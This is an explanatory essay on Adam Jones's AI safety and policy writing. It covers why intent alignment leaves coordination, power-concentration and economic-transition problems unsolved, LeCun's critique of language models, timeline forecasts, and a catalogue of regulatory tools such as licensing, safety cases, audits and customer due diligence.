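# Adam Jones's essays on AI safety and policy at adamjones.me

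## Who Adam Jones is and what the essays assume

Adam Jones writes about AI safety and AI policy on the personal site adamjones.me and works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AI safety is the effort to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing serious harm. AI policy, or AI governance, concerns the laws, institutions and company practices that could help prevent that harm. Jones's essays discuss, among other topics, the dangers that would remain even if engineers learned to make AI systems obedient, and whether anyone could enforce rules on the companies that build them.

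Before joining Anthropic, Jones led talent programmes at BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety, and ran its large AI Safety Fundamentals courses. Jones also advised the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI safety policy. At Anthropic, Jones works on infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and wants to use it to make models good at safety research and at defensive tasks such as detecting pandemics. Jones also works on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A public directory of developers' blogs, rssed, lists several talks by Jones on the protocol. The talk titles name Anthropic as Jones's employer, and one includes the job title "Tech Lead".

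In January 2025 Jones was still recruiting for BlueDot, so the essays on regulating AI companies date from before Jones worked for one.

### The essays

Jones posted the main essays on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use:

- February 2024: *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?*, a check of companies' conduct against non-binding safety promises they made to governments in 2023.
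- May 2024: *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance*, which contains the proposal for a chip register. Compute governance means regulating AI through the specialised chips needed to train and run it.
- August 2024: *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of concrete governance practices.
- October 2024: *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS Regulations*, on EU and UK cybersecurity rules for essential services and certain digital providers.
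- January 2025: *Alignment is not all you need*, on coordination, power and economics as problems separate from alignment.
- January 2025: *Policymakers don't have access to paywalled articles*, a plea for open-access research.
- January 2025: *AI safety content you could create*, a self-described "scrappy" list of gaps in the literature.

The blog holds dozens of further posts on AI, some of them written for BlueDot. Several address Britain in particular, with proposals to support whistleblowers and to give AI companies a safe harbour from competition law when they cooperate on safety. Others are technical, such as *A rough plan for AI alignment assuming short timelines*. One subject runs through the whole sequence. Among the older posts is *How might AI-enabled oligarchies arise?*, and the three newest in rssed's listing are *How AGI could kill US democracy*, *Open source doesn't solve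 AI power concentration* and *UBI doesn't solve AI power concentration*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities; UBI is universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.)

### Many hands or few

On his site's home page, Jones presents the worry about power as a dilemma. If many people control powerful AI, some may misuse it catastrophically, for instance for bioterrorism, but if only a few people control it, the world might end up in a stable totalitarian state. Both cases assume that humans can control the systems at all, which Jones does not take for granted.

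Restricting access to dangerous tools keeps them from terrorists but concentrates power in whoever does the restricting, and spreading access does the reverse. A middle course may still exist, and Jones has spent some time looking for one. In January 2025 he spent over 100 hours reading more than 50 AI safety plans and interviewing researchers, and published the results as BlueDot Impact's *Key paths, plans and strategies to AI safety success* (2025).

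Several routes in that survey bear on the dilemma. A coalition of countries could develop powerful AI first, in a shared laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN. This would keep the number of developers small while giving many states a say. States could also agree not to build the most dangerous systems and send inspectors to check. Or societies could strengthen their defences until they could survive wide access to powerful AI. Jones concluded that the most promising course is probably for different groups to pursue different strategies at the same time, with loose coordination. That is a hedge, and Jones gave no estimate of how likely any route is to work.

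### Advanced AI and two kinds of alignment

Jones uses "advanced AI" to mean a more competent version of existing systems, one that can do what most remote workers can. Such a system would be superhuman in many fields and about as good as people in almost every economically important field. A footnote to *Alignment is not all you need* describes a model that operates ordinary computer interfaces, calls software tools directly where that is faster than clicking, and reasons well across many subjects, perhaps through reinforcement learning on its chains of reasoning. It also carries out whole job tasks from beginning to end, after training on demonstrations and feedback from millions of experts. Jones expected real systems to be stranger than this but thought the sketch was enough for the argument.

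The threshold is deliberately practical. A system could meet it without being conscious, having a robot body or being able to drive a car. It is still demanding, because a job is more than a series of separate tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects very rapid progress, still called it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The reason given in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is that such models lack basic abilities to learn.

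In the essay, Jones described misalignment as AI systems not trying to do what we want, without settling who "we" are. After publication, a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that "alignment" covers two different aims and asked which one Jones meant. Jones answered that it was intent alignment, which is getting an AI system to try to do what its creators intend. The other aim, value alignment, is the larger one of getting a system to act in the interests of humanity as a whole.

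An AI can be intent-aligned without being value-aligned. Jones's example was an AI that works faithfully in the best interests of its creators, which could suit them and be bad for everyone else. Another commenter, who had argued that alignment would take care of the economic problem, then conceded having switched between the two meanings partway through. Jones preferred the narrower definition because it splits a large problem into parts that people can work on separately, and because many people seemed to be aiming at it. Jones granted that value alignment would probably also solve the problems of power and economics, so the essay's claim that alignment is not enough is about intent alignment.

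### A few years away

At the start of the same essay, Jones assumes that humanity "might" develop human-level AI within the next few years, and tells readers who reject this assumption that the article is probably not for them. Jones does not argue the point there, but a footnote cites an earlier Jones post on how more computing power and data might get AI to that level, and the first part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. For the opposing case, it cites Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang's summary of why transformative AI might be hard to achieve.

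The assumption makes the problems urgent, since Jones wants solutions in place before advanced AI arrives. It also supports the fear that institutions will have no time to adjust. Jones contrasts an industrial revolution that took about 60 years with an AI transition that might take three years. If advanced AI took several decades to arrive instead, people could still lose their economic leverage to it, but governments would have longer to prepare and rivals would have longer to catch up with whoever was ahead.

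In the footnote, Jones also cites Yann LeCun, though LeCun is among the best-known sceptics of AI safety concerns. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years chief AI scientist at Meta, is quoted as saying that humanlike or superhuman intelligence "may not be decades but it's several years" away. "Several years" is looser than "the next few years", and LeCun did not expect the systems that companies are now building to get there. Jones wrote a separate post about LeCun's reasons.

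### LeCun's case against language models

Jones (2025), in *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, summarised LeCun's talk "Mathematical Obstacles on the Way to Human-Level AI" for readers who don't know the mathematics. The talk criticises large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

LeCun first argues that such models learn slowly, because they need a great many examples while people and animals need few. He adds that text carries much less information, measured in bits, than people take in through their senses, and concludes that general intelligence will require training on sensory data such as video.

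A model that writes one token at a time chooses among a number of possible continuations that grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token answer has 50,000^10 possible forms, or about 10^47. LeCun treats only one of them as correct, which would make the model almost always wrong. Video is harder still, because there are even more possible next frames and the world is only partly predictable. But the number of possibilities alone doesn't prove that the model is almost always wrong, because a model does not pick at random, most questions have more than one acceptable answer, and a model can go back and fix a mistake.

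LeCun's last complaint is that current systems do as much work on an easy problem as on a hard one. The usual reply is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and so uses more computation where it needs more. LeCun considers this a trick. He instead wants a system that keeps searching until it finds an answer that satisfies an objective.

In the design he proposes, one module generates possible actions. A second, the world model, predicts the outcome of each, using sensory input, memory and random noise that represents what can't be known in advance. Two more modules score each predicted outcome, one for how well it serves the task and the other for safety. The system takes the best-scoring action and repeats the cycle. In Jones's example, the task module might hold "maximise making paperclips" and the safety module "don't destroy earth".

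LeCun wants safety to come from this structure rather than from later fine-tuning. But Jones notes that the talk didn't cover how the two scores combine. If the system adds them, a large enough gain in paperclips can outweigh a loss in safety, which can't happen if safety is a fixed limit. Either way, someone has to write a safety score that captures what people care about, and that is a large part of the alignment problem.

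Jones wrote "I disagree with Yann" at the top of the summary and put the rebuttal in a separate post, *Why I disagree with Yann LeCun on whether LLMs could scale to AGI*. Jones's definition of advanced AI is based on improved versions of current models and includes trained chains of reasoning, citing OpenAI's o3. LeCun considers such reasoning only a trick. LeCun also wants developers to release AI openly, so that people can choose among assistants with different languages, cultures and values, but Jones doubts that open release would spread power fairly.

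The dispute over LLMs matters for safety. According to the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, which relies partly on Jones's summary, LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that LLMs are uncontrollable. But he thinks they are too weak to be a threat, so he sees no immediate need to work on aligning superhuman AI. If LLMs turn out to be stronger than he expects, his view that they are uncontrollable becomes alarming.

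### The timing dispute in late 2026

LeCun has not changed his position. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, and considers LLMs a dead end. He also dismissed the danger when speaking to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul that October, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours while no fully self-driving car exists, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Korea Herald. He acknowledged, however, that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, which he said was because the sequences involved are predictable.

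That is a large concession for Jones's purposes. Remote workers write code, analyse figures and produce documents but do not drive, so the failures LeCun now stresses lie mostly outside the definition of advanced AI. Long mathematical proofs are also hard to reconcile with the claim that a model predicting token by token will almost always go wrong.

AI's progress in mathematics also changed Patel's forecast. Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel forecast AI equal to the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel points to an AI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours.

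The inference from mathematics to AI research depends on what researchers in each field want. Mathematicians want new concepts, and the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can supply them. AI laboratories mostly want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can test a recipe by running it. Persistent search through well-defined problems should therefore be more useful in AI research. Patel also cites signs that the process has begun. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

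In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation from late November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a later median date for full automation, 2040. The main disagreement is over whether AI can speed up AI research while the supply of chips and human-made data stays roughly fixed. If it can, each improvement makes the next one easier, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a loop and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo accepts LeCun's opening point that current models learn inefficiently from data, but expects this weakness to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

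None of these forecasts uses Jones's threshold of a competent remote worker. AI that surpasses every human expert is well beyond that, so advanced AI in Jones's sense could arrive sooner than any of these dates. Jones also claimed only that it might arrive soon, and Erdil's one-in-five chance of something stronger before 2029 makes that a serious possibility. If full automation comes around 2040, Erdil's median, governments will have had some fifteen years from the January 2025 essay to deal with the problems Jones raised, instead of the few that Jones feared.

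## Why Jones thinks solving alignment is not enough

In *Alignment is not all you need*, Jones argues that solving alignment would not be enough to make the world safe. People who worry about advanced AI usually sort the dangers into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment. Jones starts from this list and treats the first two as largely manageable, because more capable systems will make fewer mistakes, and societies already have ways to stop terrorists and can strengthen their defences. Misalignment is much harder, so someone who thinks this way may wrongly conclude that solving it would be enough.

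Jones argues that three problems could remain even if researchers solve intent alignment, so that AI systems try to do what their creators intend. Competition could still push developers to deploy unsafe AI, which Jones calls the coordination problem. If countries solve that too, whoever first controls advanced AI could dominate everyone else permanently, which is the power distribution problem. Even if the winner is kind, people will have lost the economic usefulness that makes others treat them well, which is the economic transition problem. Jones did not consider these worries new, but had not seen them set out briefly in one place.

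### The coordination problem

The first company or country to deploy advanced AI could gain a lot, so all of them have a reason to hurry. A developer in a hurry may apply a known alignment method badly, but slowing down to do it properly may mean losing the lead to a less careful rival. National laws can't fix this alone, because frontier AI companies are based in several countries. An international agreement might, but states negotiate slowly, and agreement is hardest when cheats would gain a lot and are hard to stop. Jones thought compute governance offered some hope of enforcement but saw little practical action on it.

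A commenter on LessWrong argued that a company has as much reason to apply a working alignment solution as it had to look for one, because it would die along with everyone else if it didn't. Jones replied that this argument fails for value alignment, which a company can do well without. The commenter has a point about intent alignment, though, since no company wants an AI that ignores its orders. The remaining danger is that a company with a rival close behind may test its system less than it otherwise would and wrongly conclude that it is safe. How much this matters depends on whether the solution is quick and easy to check, or takes months and still leaves room for doubt.

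### The power distribution problem

If every developer deploys only intent-aligned AI, whoever controls the most capable systems controls most of the world's productive capacity. Advanced AI might replace workers instead of multiplying their output as industrial machines did. The first owner of such AI could develop overwhelmingly superior weapons, outcompete every other economy and set global policy. Jones doubts that ordinary regulation would help, because a regulator can't enforce rules against someone with far better technology.

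One remedy, which Jones associates with LeCun, is to give everyone access. But that depends on the goodwill of the first owner, whose power is the problem. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, would not equalise power either. Anyone could copy the model, but an owner of a million chips could run far more copies than an owner of ten. The advantage would pass from whoever trained the model to whoever has the most computing power, and terrorists would have the model too. This is a good argument that open weights would not make power equal, but a weaker one that they would make no difference. Power would be less concentrated if twenty states and companies could run the best model than if only one could.

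The same commenter doubted that concentration was a problem at all. They argued that if many people owned superhuman AI, a single owner seeking revenge against the world would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They added that nobody should want a well-meaning winner of the race to share AI with others who might not mean well, and that nobody could force a malicious winner to share it. Jones accepted most of this but replied that people should act before anyone has won, while they can still affect how the winner is likely to behave. The commenter agreed and suggested keeping "revenge-seeking psychopaths" out of the leadership of AI labs.

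Good leaders are a fragile safeguard, though. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that if a sole ruler turns corrupt, or a later transfer of power goes wrong, nobody else can fix it. They give the example of the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary concentration of power passed to Stalin.

Another reader expected governments to decide the matter, because a state is likely to take control of any company whose technology is vital to national security. That would transfer the power to the state without reducing it. Jones's explanation for why people had paid so little attention to the problem also involves governments. They and AI companies have often shaped the discussion, and they find it awkward to write about risks in which they are the villains.

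One reader objected to the name itself. "Power distribution" seems to assume that the answer is to spread power around, the reader argued, and it merges four tasks:

- resolving conflicting interests fairly;
- stopping anyone from seizing the systems or handing them to someone irresponsible;
- giving the parties good reasons to trust the arrangement;
- winning enough support to put it into practice.

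Jones did not reply. The distinction is useful because a measure can help with one task and hurt another. For example, a laboratory shared by thirty countries might be easier to trust than a national one but harder to protect from theft.

### The economic transition problem

Even if the winner chooses not to dominate anyone, AI still does all the jobs, so most people have nothing to sell. Jones reports that people discussing this problem keep proposing universal basic income, but he objects that most proposals don't explain why anyone would keep paying it or how it would reach people in other countries. Countries that live off natural resources tend to develop poor institutions and high inequality, and a world that lives off AI might do the same, because the people receiving the income would offer nothing in return. The United States might share the profits of its AI companies with Americans,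 but Jones finds it hard to imagine the country sharing them with Russia and China.

A reader asked why ordinary people should need economic power as long as they receive the benefits. Jones's essay implies that people without leverage can't make sure the benefits continue. But people can have leverage without working. In many democracies, for example, governments treat pensioners well because they vote. So Jones's argument also has to assume that political rights would not survive long once people had lost their economic value. Jones doesn't defend this assumption in the essay, though Drago and Laine later tried to.

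### Markets, new jobs and art

Jones argues against relying on AI to solve these problems, because AI capable of solving them may arrive only when the problems do. Jones also does not expect markets to help, because an efficient market would replace workers faster and concentrate wealth before governments could react.

Jones thinks AI might do the new jobs too. Some economists disagree because of comparative advantage. They argue that even if AI is better at everything, its time is limited, so people can still earn something by doing the work in which they are least far behind. Jones rejects this in a footnote without explaining why. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who gives reasons why a wage might not be enough to live on. A large number of AI workers could make labour cheap compared with capital and land, and people, unlike AI, need food. Barnett put the chance of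 wages falling below subsistence before 2045 at about one in three.

The present labour market gives some early evidence of AI's effects, though it can't show what will happen once AI can take over almost any job. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap of 4–5%. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This resembles the first stage of what Drago and Laine call "pyramid replacement", in which companies stop hiring juniors and only later dismiss staff, from the bottom up. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its recent average, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but the researchers also point to higher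 interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

The same study gives some support to those who expect other work to appear. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. However, about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The World Economic Forum forecasts a net gain of 89 million jobs worldwide, according to Tilo (2026) in *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain*. McKinsey assumes that labour markets will adjust much as they did to earlier technologies, but Jones expects advanced AI to prevent this.

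Jones thinks manual work would protect people from AI only temporarily, because millions of AI engineers could speed up robotics. Even before the robots arrive, AI could do the planning on a building site and leave simple physical tasks that anyone could do, so displaced office workers would crowd into these jobs and wages would crash. The McKinsey report suggests that credential requirements could limit this influx. It lists construction and healthcare among the growing fields, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a certificate or similar credential. Such requirements would protect the wages of people already in those jobs but disadvantage people trying to enter.

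Jones is even less hopeful about art. He claimed that AI was already displacing human artists in competitions and in the market for everyday art, and that a taste for human work would support only a small niche, like the market for handmade tools. Figures from the music service Deezer, reported in Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, complicate the first claim. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be less than half a percent of all streams.

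AI music has flooded Deezer without attracting much of an audience. Company policy may explain this more than taste does, since Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. Jones's main point holds even if listeners stay loyal to human musicians, because that loyalty would not help the millions of people in other occupations.

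### How fast the change could come

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share Jones's view that AI will be transformative and that alignment is only one of the defences the world needs. But while Jones fears a transition of perhaps three years, they expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs serious reform, and reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove these constraints.

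The hiring figures fit a slow transition better than a sudden one. But Jones's coordination problem is a reason to doubt that institutions will always slow the transition. A company that keeps slow human procedures while its rivals drop them will lose business, and a country may face the same pressure. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could delay automation, but they expect competition to push strongly against delay. Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right, a slow transition makes Jones's problems less urgent by giving governments time to prepare, but doesn't solve them, because workers still lose their leverage.

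### How much depends on the kind of alignment

Jones grants that value alignment would probably solve the power and economic problems too, but it would make the coordination problem harder. A company keeps the benefit of making its AI obedient but shares the benefit of making its AI serve everyone, so it has less reason to invest in the latter. Someone would also have to decide whose values count, and Jones lists moral philosophy among the problems the essay leaves aside.

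The commenter who had thought alignment would make human economic power unnecessary then suggested two ways intent alignment could lead to a good outcome. The winners could let all of humanity vote on what the AI should do, or they could use their obedient AI to build a value-aligned one and put it in charge. On this view the economic problem is part of the power problem, because the outcome depends on the winners' good intentions. This argument is persuasive if there is a single winner. But if hundreds of companies and states own advanced AI and compete with one another, no single owner can hand control to humanity, and they can all still stop employing people.

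### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine focus on this more crowded world. Jones had taken the term "intelligence curse" from Drago, then a colleague at BlueDot, and thanked both of them for conversations that sharpened his essay. Their work therefore develops Jones's argument but is not independent support for it.

Jones starts with the reasons states and companies treat ordinary people well. People bring in taxes and profits, which makes schools, roads and fair courts good investments. They can also threaten those in power through votes or revolt. Once revenue comes from AI, the economic reason disappears. A state that no longer needs educated workers has little reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

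Oil states give some idea of what might follow, and their experience varies. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers try to keep the money for themselves but build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway did better than either, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per person, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it discovered oil.

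These cases count against the simplest version of Jones's argument, because some rulers provided for people whose labour they did not need. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken people's political leverage too. A government could use AI surveillance to detect a revolt early and autonomous drones to defeat it. That leaves democracy as the main protection, and they think few countries are as well governed as Norway. A basic income might therefore last where elections and courts remain strong.

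Drago and Laine's remedy has three parts. Defensive technology should make catastrophes less likely, so that governments have less reason to centralise AI. AI should spread widely, first as tools that make people more productive and later as systems that individuals control. Reformers should tie institutions more closely to the public. Jones's objection about open weights applies to the second part, because someone with a personal AI still depends on whoever owns the chips. Drago and Laine expect ownership to have spread by then, which Jones finds hard to secure.

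A LessWrong commenter thought the essays focused on the wrong danger, since economic pressure works slowly and AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying could take power from people sooner. The reply in defense of the essays was that economic pressure acts faster when technology changes faster, and that coups become easier once the economy can run without the population. The commenter answered that rapid change would speed up coups at least as much. That seems right, and it is a reason to address coups, propaganda and lobbying first, though not to ignore economic pressure.

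### Losing influence without a winner

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control with no winner. As AI takes over more roles in the systems that run society, ordinary incentives could erode human influence over those systems, without any single breakthrough or hostile AI. Jones's sequence includes a moment when the first owner of advanced AI might choose to be generous, but the gradual version may have no such moment, so good leadership at one company offers little protection. The gradual version still depends on uninterrupted technological progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies as an assumption they share.

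In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame an economy that depends on growth. They would cap resource use, treat AI as a commons and favour building tools that extend people's autonomy rather than building AI agents. But a country that adopted these limits on its own could fall behind its rivals, so their programme would first have to overcome the coordination problem Jones describes.

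### The work Jones wanted others to do

Later in January 2025, in *AI safety content you could create*, Jones asked others to help with the problems beyond alignment. Few people were working on them, perhaps because the AI safety community did not understand them well, had the wrong skills and lacked organisations to work on them. Jones hoped to draw in economists, international relations scholars and military strategists, who might notice things AI researchers had missed.

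One request was for short, readable historical case studies that drew lessons for AI:

- **Nuclear weapons:** why did the states that had them not immediately use them to dominate their adversaries? The answer could bear on how the first owner of advanced AI would behave.
- **Norway's oil:** what gave Norwegian leaders the incentive to share the wealth, and could other countries build such institutions quickly?
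- **Human cloning:** how did countries manage to agree not to do it? Jones warned that the comparison might be poor, since cloning offers less obvious rewards than AI.
- **CFCs:** why did countries act so quickly against these ozone-destroying chemicals when climate change has proved so much harder?

Drago and Laine's answer, in essays published three months later, is discouraging because Norway had good institutions before it had oil. Jones had also noticed a difference that makes AI the harder case. Educated Norwegians could still earn their country more money by working, but people in an economy run by AI might not be able to.

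Jones worried that publicising the power problem could do harm, because some officials who learn that the first owner of advanced AI might dominate the world may decide to get there first. Jones therefore preferred to publicise the coordination and economic problems. This is in tension with Jones's earlier advice to influence the winner before the race is over, because people can hardly do that without knowing what the winner stands to gain.

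The other large request was for complete plans. Jones had spent weeks looking for a series of concrete actions that would make the world safe in the long term, and found none that was clear and well known. Many plans went no further than dealing with misalignment, or called for a pause without explaining how to bring one about. This search led to the BlueDot survey of over 50 plans, which also showed how some strategies could reinforce each other. For instance, deterrence might stop most dangerous projects, while stronger defences helped society withstand the rest.

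## Explaining AI governance to newcomers and officials

A plan for AI safety achieves little until someone turns it into specific duties for specific companies. In 2024, Jones thought newcomers had no good place to learn what those duties might be. Existing overviews divided AI governance into broad kinds of work, such as developing policy or campaigning for it, but didn't explain what the policies would require. Several people in the field had complained to Jones that there was little research on the available practices. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, which Jones posted that August, describes each practice separately so readers can go straight to any of them.

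The main aim was to help newcomers contribute. Many people on the BlueDot courses wanted to work on governance but didn't know where to start, and new researchers often set off in unproductive directions. Jones also wanted people to agree on terms, because even experienced researchers misunderstand each other. For example, Jones uses "evaluation" for standardised tests of what an AI system can do. The UK government's AI Safety Institute also included red-teaming, in which testers probe a system for flaws in a more open-ended way. Apollo Research, a safety lab, uses the word for any systematic measurement of an AI system's properties. The difference matters once a law requires evaluations, because a company could run a cheap multiple-choice test and say it had complied.

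### The catalogue

Jones put each practice at the stage of an AI system's life where it fits best, while noting that many are useful at several stages. The article has 25 main headings:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Before training | Compute governance; data input controls (keeping dangerous material out of the training data); licensing; on-chip mechanisms (chip features that reveal or limit how people use the chips); safety cases |
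| After training | Evaluations; red-teaming; third-party auditing |
| After deployment | Abuse monitoring; agent identification; customer due diligence; human in the loop; identifying AI-made or human-made content; input and output filtering; progressive delivery (gradual release); responsible disclosure programmes (ways for the public to report problems); a right to object to automated decisions; transparency requirements |
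| At any stage | Analysis of risks and incidents; audit logging; cyber and information security; policy implementation, including the design of regulators; societal adaptation; taxes; whistleblowing |

Some headings cover several practices. Under whistleblowing, for instance, Jones discusses legal protection for people who report dangers and the lack of a body to report them to. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from taking concerns to a regulator. He expected this to cost him $1.7 million, 85% of what his family owned. OpenAI later changed its exit contracts. But in Britain, even someone free to speak had no obvious official body to approach. The nearest fit Jones could find was the competition regulator.

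Most entries end with an introductory text. Ten have question marks instead, because Jones found no text that was easy for a newcomer to follow, free to read and about advanced AI. Someone looking for a project may find these gaps among the most useful parts of the article.

### Licences, safety cases and audits

Under a licensing system, companies need official permission to train or deploy AI models above some level of capability. A regulator could license the whole company, as with banks, or approve individual training runs, as with clinical trials. Jones expected licensing to cover only the largest or most capable models, with a threshold that officials would have to keep updating.

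Jones names several drawbacks of licensing. Licences could concentrate the market in a few companies, which is especially awkward for Jones given the power distribution problem. They could also slow the spread of beneficial AI, including AI that helps people defend themselves against harm, and might make regulators overconfident. Companies could use their licensed status to promote harmful products that the licence doesn't cover, as some financial firms have done.

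A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. The developer first defines the system, lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable and justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part and from how they interact. An auditor or red team can write an opposing "risk case", and a regulator can weigh the two before deciding.

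Jones names no drawback here, but an obvious one is that the company that wants to release the system also writes the argument for releasing it. A risk case helps only if the official who reads both arguments can tell which is better. Elsewhere in the article, Jones points out that governments pay far less than AI companies and often hire on largely irrelevant criteria. The official may therefore know less than the people who wrote either argument.

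In third-party auditing, outside experts examine a company's AI systems, the way it develops them and the environment they run in. Jones thought such audits were difficult in 2024 for several reasons:

- Giving auditors a model's weights creates a risk of theft.
- Auditors can work through an online interface instead, but nobody had a clear way to let them study a model's internal workings like that.
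- No well-regarded, comprehensive standard or certificate showed who was a competent auditor.
- An audit that finds problems gives the company a headache, and no law required one.

Better technology could solve the access problems, but the last obstacle needs legislation, because companies with a lot to hide otherwise have little reason to let auditors in.

### Checking who the customer is

Jones took customer due diligence from finance, where firms must investigate their clients to prevent financial crime. A bank first identifies a customer by asking for personal details or, if the customer is a company, who ultimately owns it. It then verifies the answers, perhaps with an identity document and a video selfie. Next, it asks what the customer does and how they plan to use the account, and checks company registers, fraud databases and the customer's online presence. It then draws up a risk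 profile, which determines what activity would look suspicious. The bank updates the profile regularly and reports very suspicious activity to law enforcement.

Jones thought AI companies could copy this process almost exactly. The main change would be in the risk profile, which would have to show whether a customer has a good reason to use a dangerous capability. Jones gives three examples:

- A professor of synthetic biology at a recognised laboratory should be able to ask about making new pathogens, but questions about cyberattacks from the same person would be suspicious.
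- A security firm that attacks computer systems in order to find their weaknesses, and can prove that it is legitimate, should get help with cyberattacks. Questions about pathogens would be suspicious.
- A client that claims to be such a firm, but whose identity doesn't add up or who may have ties to a hostile state's intelligence services, should get no access at all. The AI company might also report it to law enforcement.

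The same question can be acceptable from one customer and alarming from another, so a filter that checks only the question has to refuse both or help both.

Anthropic, where Jones now works, adopted a similar approach in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable was for general use and passed queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. These safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Access has since widened, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the newest Mythos through two verification programmes.

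The cybersecurity programme includes most of Jones's steps. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants give details of their organisation and of the person applying, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. For identity checks, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the applicant's ID and selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification* acknowledges that this is "a meaningful ask", and Jones's entry doesn't discuss the loss of privacy. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three.

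The professor and the security firm would get about the access Jones wanted. The trade site VKTR reported in June that Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber protections. The doubtful client would get more access than Jones wanted. Anthropic can refuse it Mythos, but Fable is available to all users, so the client would lose only the extra capabilities.

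Anthropic is therefore relying on Fable's safeguards to work against people it has never checked. It also can't stop a rejected applicant from going to a less careful competitor, or to a model with published weights, whose safeguards users can cheaply remove. Banks have less of this problem because the law requires their competitors to run checks too.

### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do something close to parts of these four practices, but neither law makes any of the four compulsory. Under the EU Act, these developers must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of training compute. Notification resembles a weak form of licensing, but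 developers don't have to wait for permission. They can also do the required testing themselves.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, comes closest to requiring safety cases. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduce that risk and protect unreleased weights. They must update it at least once a year. But the framework describes a company's procedures and doesn't have to argue that a particular system is safe, as a safety case would. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum standard. It argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks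 because it considers them unimportant.

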